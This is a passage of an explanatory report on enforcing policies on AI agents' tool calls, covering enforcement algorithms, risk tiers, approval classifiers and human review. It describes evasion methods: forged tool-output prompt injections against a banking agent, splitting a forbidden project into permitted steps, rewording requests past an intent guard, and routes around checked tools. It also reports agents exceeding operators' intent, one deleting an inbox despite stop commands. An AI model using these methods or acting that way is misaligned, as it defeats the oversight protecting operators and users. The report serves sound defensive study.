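*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives a short algorithm for the enforcement point. The algorithm works for any program that calls tools, with or without a model.

- Line 1 evaluates the call against the policies and a stored state, which contains budgets and earlier calls. The decision is to allow, deny, require approval or transform.
- Line 2 logs the decision.
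- Lines 3 and 4 return an error if the decision is to deny.
- Lines 5 and 6 request approval if the decision requires it.
- Lines 7 and 8 return an error if the reviewer rejects the call. Lines 9 and 10 only close the two conditions.
- Line 11 makes any changes that the decision specifies, such as cleaning up a parameter.
- Line 12 runs the tool.
- Line 13 removes secrets, such as private keys, from the output.
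- Line 14 updates the stored state, so the next decision takes this call into account.
- Lines 15 and 16 log the outcome and return the cleaned output.

The algorithm blocks a call only if the decision is to deny or the reviewer rejects it. If a bug made line 1 return an empty result, the call would still run at line 12. *ActGov* (2026), another design for checking agents' actions, uses the safer rule of running the tool if and only if the result is "allow". Sigdel and Baral's algorithm also applies changes to the call after approval, so the call that runs may not be the one the reviewer saw.

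The late update to the stored state can also let calls exceed the budget. If two calls arrive together, both may pass line 1 using the last unit of the same budget. If a tool crashes at line 12, line 14 may never run, so the budget would not count the attempt. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent policies, counts an attempt against the quota once the check admits it, even if the tool later fails.

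### One policy and two calls

The security firm might write this policy for its scanning agents:

1. Permit a scan if the agent's grant includes the scanner and a current contract covers every target address.
2. Deny a scan if any target is a medical device.
3. Require approval if the scan will exploit the flaws it finds.
4. Deny any call that no rule permits.

When several rules apply, a denial overrides a requirement for approval, which overrides a permission. The hospital's contract runs until June 30 and covers addresses 192.0.2.1 to 192.0.2.254. The hospital's inventory lists patient monitors at 192.0.2.200 to 192.0.2.210.

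On June 12 the agent proposes a scan of 192.0.2.40 that only detects flaws. The grant includes the scanner, the contract is current and the address is in range, so rule 1 permits the call. The target is not a medical device and the scan will not exploit anything, so rules 2 and 3 do not apply. The policy therefore allows the call, and the algorithm logs the decision and runs the scanner.

Later that day the agent proposes to scan 192.0.2.190 to 192.0.2.205 and exploit any flaws. Rule 1 permits this call and rule 3 requires approval for it, but rule 2 denies it because the last six addresses belong to patient monitors. The denial overrides the other two rules, so the algorithm returns an error at line 4 without asking a reviewer. Sigdel and Baral's design attaches a reason and a suggested fix to each refusal. The agent could use these to propose a scan that stops at 192.0.2.199, which would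 still need approval under rule 3.

Under permit-overrides, the second call would have run and attacked the monitors. Even under the firm's own policy, the decision point would have allowed the first call to scan a medical device if a nurse had moved a monitor to 192.0.2.40 that morning and nobody had updated the inventory.

### Instructions compared with a proxy

Uppala tested whether an instruction can replace a check outside the model. In each of the experiment's 200 adversarial tasks, the most relevant tool was outside the agent's authorized domain. In one task, a user told an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund, which required a payments tool.

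Three models attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, they received tools from both domains and no guidance. In the second, they received the same tools and an instruction that listed the authorized ones and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy removed the unauthorized tools from the list before the model received it, and checked each call again before running it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorized tool.

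| Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | Behind the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Uppala acknowledges that the zeros follow from the design, because the models could not select a tool missing from the list. The results for instructions are more informative, since instructions reduced violations by very different amounts in different models and did not eliminate them in any.

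The exact rates may not hold for agents in ordinary use. The experiment forced the models to call some tool, so they could not decline a request as a deployed agent might. Two of the models are also small, and newer ones might follow the list more closely. The proxy decides by domain, so a payments agent behind it could still refund the wrong customer.

Uppala also tested 140 legitimate requests, this time letting the models choose whether to call a tool. Replacing the prompt's list with the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, and barely changed Haiku's, from 19.3% to 18.6%. The proxy did not refuse any authorized call that a model attempted, so refusals cannot explain Qwen's decline. Changing the list of visible tools can itself change which one a model picks.

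### Two policies in one contest

*Before the Tool Call* reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. At the easiest level, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, but at the hardest, none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

Both levels used the same model and the Open Agent Passport's check, so the comparison is between two policies and cannot show the effect of adding a check. The easiest level allowed payments to any recipient, with high limits. Transfers at that level complied with the policy, so the 74.6% measures how often people persuaded the model to make a payment that the rules allowed. In another 202 attempts, the model never produced a tool call.

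The policy at the hardest level gave the agent no payment capability and a limit of zero dollars. It therefore blocked all of a payment agent's legitimate work, including transfers to approved customers. A bank could get the same result by disconnecting the payment tool. One passage in the paper says this level allowed transfers to approved recipients within limits, but the companion study confirms that the agent could not make payments. Participants also chose which levels to attempt, so the two groups may have differed.

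The companion study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check, a comparison the contest itself could not make. At the three middle levels, the policy permitted payments to some recipients and not others. Models without the check paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials (0.18%). Models with the check made no such payments in 69,297 trials, though 25,370 of those trials included a successful payment. The check denied 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it received at these levels, 148 of them because of the recipient.

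The most effective attack technique was to forge a message that looked like output from the agent's recipient-verification tool. It led seven of the 14 models to pay at least one forbidden recipient and accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments. The check stopped this attack because it compared the actual recipient with the approved list and ignored the conversation.

The result is strong evidence that the check enforced its list of recipients, but it covers only one tool in a simulated bank. The 140 failures came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, so they represent far fewer than 140 independent attacks. Allowing for this, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on failures with the check in place at 0.38% per session. Every payment request came from an attack, so the study does not measure how often the check would block an honest customer. A payment to an approved recipient could still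 be fraudulent if the requester had no right to order it. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and has released the data so others can recompute the results.

### Effects on useful work

Sigdel and Baral tested increasingly strict rules in 225 simulated runs. Scripts replayed fixed sequences of tool calls, and the test harness altered 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid. Checking data types and restricting which tools the scripts could use blocked none of the injected unsafe calls. Adding limits on parameters and budgets blocked 59.7% of them but reduced task success from 35.6% to 13.3%. Adding approvals and redaction as well blocked 68.1% and reduced task success to 6.7%. Each of these two stricter settings also blocked 6.7% of harmless calls.

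These figures probably overstate how much the rules would hinder a capable agent, because a script replaying a fixed sequence cannot choose a different action after a refusal. The zero for type checks is odd, since the harness injected wrong types and out-of-range values, which these checks are meant to catch. The difference between the two strictest settings was not statistically significant.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that checks can help an agent finish its work. They used a simulated airline whose tools would carry out any well-formed change, even one the airline's policy forbade. Four checks written in ordinary code raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat produced almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that test. When a check rejected a call, the agent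 received the reason and could try something else. The checks also prevented forbidden changes that would have made the final result wrong. The checks added little in a retail simulation whose tools already enforced their own rules.

However, success rates can rise for reasons unrelated to enforcement. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM agent with policies at five points. An intent guard can block a request before the agent plans anything. A playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt, and a tool guide adds advice to the tool descriptions. A tool approval pauses a sensitive operation until a person approves it, and an output formatter shapes the final answer.

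Only the intent guard and the tool approval can stop an action. In the demonstration, the guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. The scenario then assumes that a reworded request gets past the guard and the agent writes code to delete a database. The tool approval catches this because it checks the operations in the code, not the user's wording.

The experiments measured how often an agent completed its tasks, not how many forbidden actions the system would block. On 26 business tasks, five policies raised an open model's success rate from 46.2% to 78.2%. Four of the policies were playbooks and the fifth was a tool guide, all written as text for the model to read. The gain is good evidence that specific instructions help an agent complete its tasks. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, the policy system's extra instructions raised GPT-4.1's token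 use from 2.7 million to 8.8 million.

### What a deterministic check guarantees

If every call goes through a deterministic check and nobody tampers with the check, no call that breaks an installed rule will run. This guarantee covers only the rules as written and the facts supplied to the check. A probabilistic classifier cannot provide the same guarantee, but it can help with requests that are hard to describe in rules.

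A policy can block legitimate actions or fail to block prohibited ones. When Reddy and colleagues audited their airline checks, the one that blocked ineligible cancellations was right all 161 times it fired. Another was right only 5% of the time, and the other calls it blocked were legitimate. A missing rule is harder to find because it produces no refusals to review. *Agenra* notes that testing against an independent description of the task may reveal the gap, but the check cannot enforce a requirement that nobody included.

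The program that runs the rule can also fail. Reddy and colleagues chose to let a call through if the check crashed, so that software faults would not block legitimate work. This is reasonable for an airline booking that staff can correct, but the system should refuse the call if nobody can undo the action.

Even a perfect rule can approve the wrong action if it relies on false facts. In an example from *Agenra*, an attacker takes over a company directory and changes an address, and the check approves a message to the attacker because its rule is to trust the directory. Some systems track where each value came from, so that an address from an untrusted web page cannot become the recipient of a payment. But this would not help if the false value came from a trusted source, as in the directory example.

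*ConfGuard* (2026), a check for agents that maintain industrial machines, compares values with a calibrated model of the machine and rejects those that are physically inconsistent. A false temperature reading may contradict the other sensors even if it comes from the correct sensor. Few facts about people and purposes can be tested this way. For example, a physical model can't show that a recipient is lying about the intended use of a drawing.

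### Permitted steps with a forbidden sum

A check that considers each call separately can approve every step of a forbidden project. *Before the Tool Call* acknowledges this weakness in the first version of the Open Agent Passport and gives the example of a large transfer split into small ones. Technical information can be split the same way. Suppose a manufacturer allows its agent to send a supplier any single component drawing for a pump, but does not want any supplier to have all 12, which would be enough to build the pump. The agent could send one supplier 12 emails, each with a different drawing, and every email would comply with the rule.

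To prevent this, the check has to remember earlier calls. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes such a check with a state that changes after each call:

s′ = Δ(s, t)

Here s is the current state, t is the proposed tool call, and Δ is the function that computes the resulting state, s′. The check computes s′ before the call runs and blocks the call if the policy forbids that state. For the pump, s could be the set of drawings a supplier already has. The check would allow the first 11 emails and block the twelfth, because s′ would then contain the whole set. The manufacturer might prefer to stop much earlier, since a competent engineer with 11 drawings can probably work out the last one.

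The designer also has to choose how much of the action history the check uses. *ActGov* evaluates a fixed set of records drawn from the history instead of the full transcript. This keeps the decision deterministic, but a rule cannot use an event that the records leave out.

Some tools make the history hard to interpret. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine that monitors agents, includes an example rule that forbids uploading a file if the agent copied it from a listed server and has not rewritten it since. The rule is precise when the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. When the agent has only a command line, the check receives each command as text and can only approximate the rule. For example, a short script could copy, rename and compress the file in one step.

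Even a complete history may cover only part of the project. Two agents with separate histories could each send six drawings to the same supplier, and a supplier with two email addresses could look like two recipients. The manufacturer can combine the records of its own agents and match addresses to companies, but it has no record of what another manufacturer sent. Someone must also identify the forbidden combination in advance. That is feasible for a pump with 12 drawings, but much harder for the biological questions Wybitul describes, where each piece of knowledge also has harmless uses.

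### Complete mediation

All of these checks depend on complete mediation, which requires every action to be checked. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it as a design principle for access to stored information. For an agent, it has to cover every way the agent can affect the outside world. If the security firm checks calls to its scanner but also gives the agent an unrestricted command line, the agent can download another scanner and run it unchecked.

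In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took actions outside the boundaries that their operators had intended.

Complete mediation means that every tool call is checked before it runs, and a correct algorithm cannot provide this by itself. *Before the Tool Call* assumes that the software running the agent will invoke the check each time, and acknowledges that nobody can prove this from the algorithm alone. *Agenra* adds that the agent must not be able to change the policy or the facts it uses, or to issue approvals, and that the path from the check to the tool needs protection from tampering.

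The firm can make the requirement easier to meet by keeping the credentials for outside systems at the enforcement point. An agent would then have no password to use if it found another route to the hospital's servers. A scan needs no password, so the firm also has to block any network traffic from the agent's machine that does not go through the enforcement point. The firm can test the arrangement by trying to reach a harmless target of its own by every route available to the agent, including the command line, the browser and any second agent. If an attempt succeeds without an entry in the decision log, the check does not cover that route.

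## Risk assessment: which actions need a closer look

A rule can permit an action whose consequences are too serious for it to run without another check. For example, the security firm's policy lets its agent exploit flaws in a client's systems under a current contract, but a person must approve each attempt. Permission establishes that the principal has the right to take an action, but not how likely the action is to cause harm or how severe that harm could be. An organization assesses these risks to decide which permitted actions can run immediately and which need further review.

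### Factors and tiers

Severity is the amount of harm an action could do. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action, and what that would take. Reach is the number of people, records or systems it affects. Likelihood of misuse depends on who is asking and what they probably want. Uncertainty is how much of this the organization does not know.

Some scales combine several factors into one number. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 for harm done by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because the user can reverse it and its effect is local. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, distinguishing a deletion the user ordered from one the agent chose on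 its own.

An organization can use such ratings to sort actions into risk tiers, with the same level of checking for every action in a tier. In this invented example, a single serious rating puts an action in the top tier.

| Permitted action | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Likelihood of misuse | Uncertainty | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a draft in the agent's own folder | Low | Yes | One file | Low | Low | None, log only |
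| Scan a client's server for flaws | Medium | Usually | One machine | Low | Medium | Second model |
| Delete the company's only backup | High | No | Whole company | Low | Low | Person |
| Send a technical drawing to a new foreign customer | High | No | Unknown | Unknown | High | Person |

Deleting the backup needs human review even though the uncertainty is low. Sending the drawing also needs review, largely because the company knows so little about the recipient.

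FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece from September 2026, proposes sorting whole systems at US agencies into three tiers: AI that only advises, agents that take reversible actions in a confined environment, and agents that can run code in production or alter important records. Classifying a system once is simpler than rating every call, but it does not separate a powerful agent's harmless calls from its dangerous ones.

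### A weighted score

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, present AgentRunner, which controls agents on a business platform for chain stores. It gives each task a risk score:

R = 0.35T + 0.25N + 0.25X + 0.15F

T is a score for the type of operation, with 0 for reading, 0.3 for a single change, 0.7 for a batch of changes and 1.0 for the most severe kind. N is the number of affected objects, scaled from 0 to 1. X is 1 if the task crosses a boundary between brands or locations and 0 otherwise. F is the failure rate of similar tasks over the previous 30 days. Pan and Hou set the weights using 120 tasks that experts had labeled.

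The score helps assign each task to one of three tiers. The light tier is for reading and low-risk operations, and the agent's calls go straight to the gateway that runs the tools. The standard tier adds a "critic", a separate model call that reviews the plan before it runs. The full tier also checks the result afterwards and tries to repair failures. A task can move to a higher tier while it is running, but the agent cannot move it to a lower one. In every tier, the gateway holds any call it rates as medium or high risk until a person confirms it.

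A batch update across several brands, with T = 0.7, N = 0.8, X = 1 and F = 0.1, scores 0.71, above the 0.60 threshold for Full. Deleting a company's only backup could have the maximum T of 1.0 and still score about 0.35, because it affects one object in one place. A weighted sum lets low ratings offset a high one, so an irreversible action may need a separate rule.

The published tier rule also appears to contain an error. Read literally, it sends every write to the Standard tier, whatever the score. But Pan and Hou intend large changes to go to the Full tier and report that 14.9% of tasks ran there, so the deployed rule is presumably different.

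A larger gap for dual-use actions is that AgentRunner's score estimates the damage from a business mistake and does not cover misuse. The score has no term for who is asking or why, so sending one pump drawing to a foreign weapons program would score about 0.1, the same as sending it to a supplier.

Pan and Hou tested the system on 537 real tasks from four weeks of use. The rate of unreviewed high-risk operations was 12.8% for an agent without checks, 0.5% for AgentRunner and 0.6% when every task went through Full. AgentRunner completed 88.9% of tasks, at less than half the cost of sending every task through Full, which completed 85.2%. Without the critic, the rate of unreviewed high-risk operations rose to 6.3%.

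Most of the remaining errors occurred in the Light tier, where the error rate was 1.2%, compared with 0.3% in Standard and zero in Full. Tiered systems generally have this weakness, because an action that scores too low skips the check that might have caught it. The three rates, weighted by each tier's share of tasks, average about 0.75% rather than the headline 0.5%, a difference of only one or two tasks. Pan and Hou ran the test on their own deployment and do not explain who decided which operations were high-risk.

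### Fixed approval levels

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, use categories instead of a score. PegasusAI Studio lets AI agents build and run scientific computations on shared computers, and it has three levels of autonomy:

- At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies.
- At "approve", the default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders freely. It needs confirmation to change anything elsewhere or to submit a computation to the shared machines.
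- At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation.

A file's location matters because a file outside the project might control the agent's own permissions. Submitting a computation requires approval even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Thareja and colleagues describe these levels but did not measure how well they prevent harm. Their evidence comes from case studies, mostly by the developers and their collaborators. In one study, the first two attempts to reconstruct an image of a black hole failed, the agent rebuilt the missing software with the user's approval, and the third run completed all 55 jobs. The approval step evidently did not prevent useful work, but nobody counted harmful actions or compared the levels. The developers have not moved any type of action to autopilot, because they first want evidence that agents can carry it out reliably without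 correction.

### Classifiers and second models

A rule-based score is easy to audit because anyone can recompute it, but it covers only the features its designers chose. A trained classifier learns from labeled examples and can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down. A second general-purpose model can review actions by reading a written policy and the task's context. Both are harder to audit than a score, and each can make different mistakes on similar inputs.

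*StepGuard* (2026) trains a classifier to judge an agent's individual steps. In one benchmark, the classifier receives the available tools, the history so far and the proposed call, and must predict whether running the call would create a safety risk. The evaluation excludes cases marked as controversial or potentially unsafe from part of this benchmark. This makes scoring cleaner, but many dual-use actions would fall into those categories.

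Error rates also depend on when the judge sees the action. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies agents for offensive security testing, distinguishes judging before execution from judging afterwards. Before execution, the judge has only the policy, the earlier steps and the proposed call. A judge that did well with complete records, including what each action did, may therefore do worse when it must decide before the action runs.

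*Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approvers that receive different information about a coding agent's commands. Qwen3Guard gets only the user's request and the command, while Claude Code's classifier gets a transcript of the session. In most tests, the system rolls back any command the approver blocks, which works for file edits but not for messages already sent.

### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results for automated approval in their coding agents. In Claude Code's "auto mode", reading and ordinary edits inside the project run without a classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most other calls go to a classifier, which first applies a fast filter with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags a call, the same model examines it again and reasons before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages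 and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for its own action, and withholding the results keeps out instructions hidden in web pages.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 ran inside a sandbox without review. A second model reviewed the other 720, which needed to leave the sandbox, and approved 713 and denied seven.

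Two later tests of auto mode produced very different results. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an independent stress test in which auto mode missed most of the actions it should have blocked.

| System and source | Test set | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
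|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 17% | – |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| Auto mode, BestHub | 253 actions in ambiguous scenarios | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |
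| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 3.9% | – |

The 17% is the most realistic of the miss rates because the actions came from real sessions, but with only 52 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user might ask the agent to "clean up" some code without agreeing to overwrite its history. The second stage cut wrongly blocked calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised misses on the same 52 actions from 6.6% to 17%.

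The 81% comes from tasks that deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets close together, so, as BestHub notes, it does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones it checked, so some of the failures came from the routes that skip the classifier. Ambiguous authority is common in dual-use work, so the stress test may be a better warning for such work than the average over ordinary coding.

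OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because Trębacz and colleagues do not give the sizes of the three synthetic or benchmark sets. The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection covers remote code execution, stolen secrets and external uploads. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, though the researchers consider most of the additional misses less serious. On MonitoringBench, the reviewer succeeds if it rejects at least one action in a harmful sequence, even if others have already run.

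Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so we can learn little about the classifier from the zeros. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% in Auto-review mode, which also restores the sandbox. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

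Both companies caution against relying on these systems alone. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, which also cannot detect harm done entirely inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Missing a harmful action is a greater risk when nobody is watching. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled runs on Anthropic's cloud normally start in auto mode, so the classifier decides on most actions that would otherwise wait for the user.

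### Asking the agent to assess itself

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent assess each consequential action before taking it. The agent identifies what it intends to do, retrieves the relevant rules and reasons in writing about whether they allow the action. It then proceeds, changes the action or escalates to a person. Some rules apply to all agents, while others apply to a workflow, a particular agent or a temporary situation such as a supply disruption. The agent must escalate if a broad rule prohibits the action outright, if the action cannot be reversed, or if the agent is unsure.

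The argument for this design is that an employee who understands a rule's purpose can apply the rule to a case its author did not foresee, which a program matching fixed conditions cannot do. An agent also has access to its full plan, while an outside classifier may receive only part of it.

Bandara and colleagues tested the method on a supermarket supply chain, with ten runs in each of four scenarios. The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, averaging 0.65 seconds per action. One error occurred in a scenario with a proposed $45,000 order and a rule requiring approval above $10,000. The researchers emphasize that all 19 escalations were justified, but 20 runs required escalation. A single numerical comparison in ordinary code would have caught the case the agent missed.

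In both errors, the agent retrieved the right rules and recognized the conflict, but reasoned to the wrong conclusion. This supports the main objection to self-assessment, that the assessor is the system being assessed. A malicious web page that changes the agent's plan can also influence the agent's judgment of that plan. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend adding a deterministic check where an application needs certainty.

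They also claim that governance inside the agent's reasoning is more robust than outside enforcement, but their experiment did not test an outside check. Their analogy with employees is also limited, since they concede that a model rereads the rules each time instead of internalizing them. Anthropic's experience suggests that outside enforcement should be kept separate from the agent's reasoning, because its classifier got worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's wishes when it was given the agent's messages and the tools' results. A separate model can avoid relying on the agent's own account, but the two models may share blind spots.

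Self-assessment is still useful if it can only add caution. An agent can trigger a review by reporting doubt, but reporting confidence should not exempt it from any check the action's tier requires.

### Why most flagged requests can be legitimate

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

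Malicious requests flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

Legitimate requests flagged: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980

Reviewers receive 20,930 requests, of which only 4.5% are malicious. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 1,744 hours, or roughly a month's work for 11 people. Another 50 malicious requests are never flagged for review.

Catching more of the malicious requests would hardly change the workload. At a 99% detection rate, reviewers would still receive 20,970 requests. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but it often means missing more malicious requests. If the classifier had the rates Anthropic reported, a 0.4% false-alarm rate on real traffic and a 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, it would flag 4,826 requests, which would take reviewers about 402 hours. It would also miss 170 malicious requests instead of 50.

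Risk tiers can help by narrowing the search to high-risk actions. Suppose 100,000 of the requests involve such actions and include 900 of the malicious ones. If the original classifier were applied only to that tier, it would flag about 2,837 requests, 30% of them malicious, and reviewing them would take 236 hours. But 145 malicious requests would get through, 100 of them because they were outside the tier.

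### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it runs, d the probability that a reviewer detects the harm, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the organization pays c and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses it, for a total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is worthwhile when this total is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

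p × L × d > c

Suppose a malicious request in the example causes a loss of $10,000, reviewers detect 80% of the malicious requests they see, and a five-minute review costs $5. For a flagged request, p is about 4.5%, so a review prevents an average loss of about $360, far more than it costs. For an unflagged request, p is about 0.005%, so a review prevents an average loss of only 41 cents. Reviewing an unflagged request is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds about $122,000, so a severe action can deserve review even when the classifier doesn't flag it.

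The result depends on d, which can be much lower than 80% when reviewers are tired or poorly informed. The formula also leaves out losses from delaying or wrongly refusing legitimate requests, but an organization can add them to c.

### Rare catastrophic losses

The formula is unreliable when L is very large and p is very small, because nobody can estimate p accurately enough. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and the other figures stay the same, a review is worthwhile when p exceeds about one in 1.6 billion. If the organization has handled a million requests without a catastrophe, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability up to about three in a million, roughly 4,800 times the break-even point. The organization would need nearly five billion independent requests without a catastrophe to lower this upper limit to the break-even point, and attackers may change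 their methods long before then.

It is also hard to put a monetary value on the loss if it includes many deaths. Expected values make the most sense when an organization can average its losses over many decisions, which it cannot do if a single loss would destroy it.

A precautionary rule requires a review of every action that could be catastrophic, so no one has to estimate p. If the rule covered all 1,000,000 requests, the reviews would take 83,333 hours and cost about $5 million, compared with 1,744 hours and $105,000 for reviewing only the flagged requests. If reviewers wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests, they would block 9,990 of them. Limiting the rule to 10,000 especially dangerous requests would reduce the work to 833 hours.

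Existing systems use narrow rules of this kind. PegasusAI Studio requires approval for every submission to shared machines, and Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside the user's trusted environment. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Such rules don't catch dangerous actions that are missing from their lists.

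## Human review: when an approval is a real decision

Human review prevents harm only if the reviewer can recognize a harmful request and stop it. The earlier cost calculation assumed reviewers detect 80% of the malicious requests they see. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands placed among their approval prompts.

An approval is a real decision when the reviewer sees what the action will actually do, understands it, has time to consider it, can refuse without penalty, and is independent of whoever requested it. If any condition fails, the log may contain a person's approval for an action that nobody judged.

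### Five conditions at 400 requests a day

A reviewer at the pump manufacturer might have to clear 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them to email a drawing to a supplier or customer.

The approval screen lists only a file name and an address, so the reviewer would have to open the drawing and look up the recipient to see what the action would do. Coding agents' prompts have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The paper counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some products show even less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a prompt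 that only asks whether to allow "this action" leaves the user to guess what the action is.

Even with the drawing open, the reviewer may not be able to tell an ordinary seal from one designed for a submarine, because that takes an engineer who knows the product. Software developers have similar trouble reviewing code they did not write. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 59% found understanding and reviewing such code very or extremely demanding.

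The reviewer has 72 seconds per request if they take no breaks. At five minutes each, the 400 reviews would take more than 33 hours. People may not even use the time they have. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of participants had to approve or deny every action of a simulated assistant and spent an average of about eight seconds on each.

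Reviewers also have an incentive to approve requests. If two of the 400 requests are improper, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time, and no colleague complains. Each refusal delays someone's order, and if the manager judges the reviewer by the size of the backlog, careful work looks like poor performance. The manufacturer could instead measure how many improper requests the reviewer catches.

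An approval is not independent when the person giving it also wants the action to happen. A salesperson who approves her own agent's messages has a reason to let a doubtful order through. An approval is also not independent when the requester controls the channel through which it arrives. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. It received two confirmations, both from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

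Better training would not help this reviewer much, because the workload alone leaves too little time to examine most requests properly. The manufacturer has to send fewer requests to review, by letting rules handle routine drawings and using a risk assessment to choose which requests the reviewer sees.

### Actions, plans, interruptions and second reviewers

When reviewers approve each action separately, they see the exact call and its parameters. This is the most precise form of review and produces the most approval prompts.

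Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, although users probably reject many plans because they want a different design, not because the plan is dangerous. A plan also leaves details open. Someone who approves "send the drawing to the supplier" has not approved a particular address, and the agent may revise its steps later. An irreversible step therefore needs its own approval even if it was in the plan.

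Supervision with a right to interrupt lets the agent proceed while a person watches. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers worked this way. They intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), less often because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Interruption suits work that is slow and reversible, but an email is sent before anyone can stop it. The stop command can also fail. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

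Two-person approval requires two people to agree before the action runs. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers who each detect 80% of harmful requests together detect 96%, while two who each detect 13.6% together detect only about 25%. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both rely on the same misleading screen, or if each assumes that the other has checked. The second reviewer adds more by consulting a different source, for instance by calling the customer while the first examines the drawing.

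Governance proposals sometimes treat different forms of human review as interchangeable. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) requires that authorized people supervise, validate or be able to override all critical decisions. A company could meet this requirement with a person who approves every payment in advance or with one who can reverse payments afterwards, but only advance approval is likely to help if the payment is going to a thief.

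### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. Both lead to hasty approvals, but they need different remedies. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue but may not reduce automation bias, because a person who trusts the agent too much may approve even the first request of the day without checking it.

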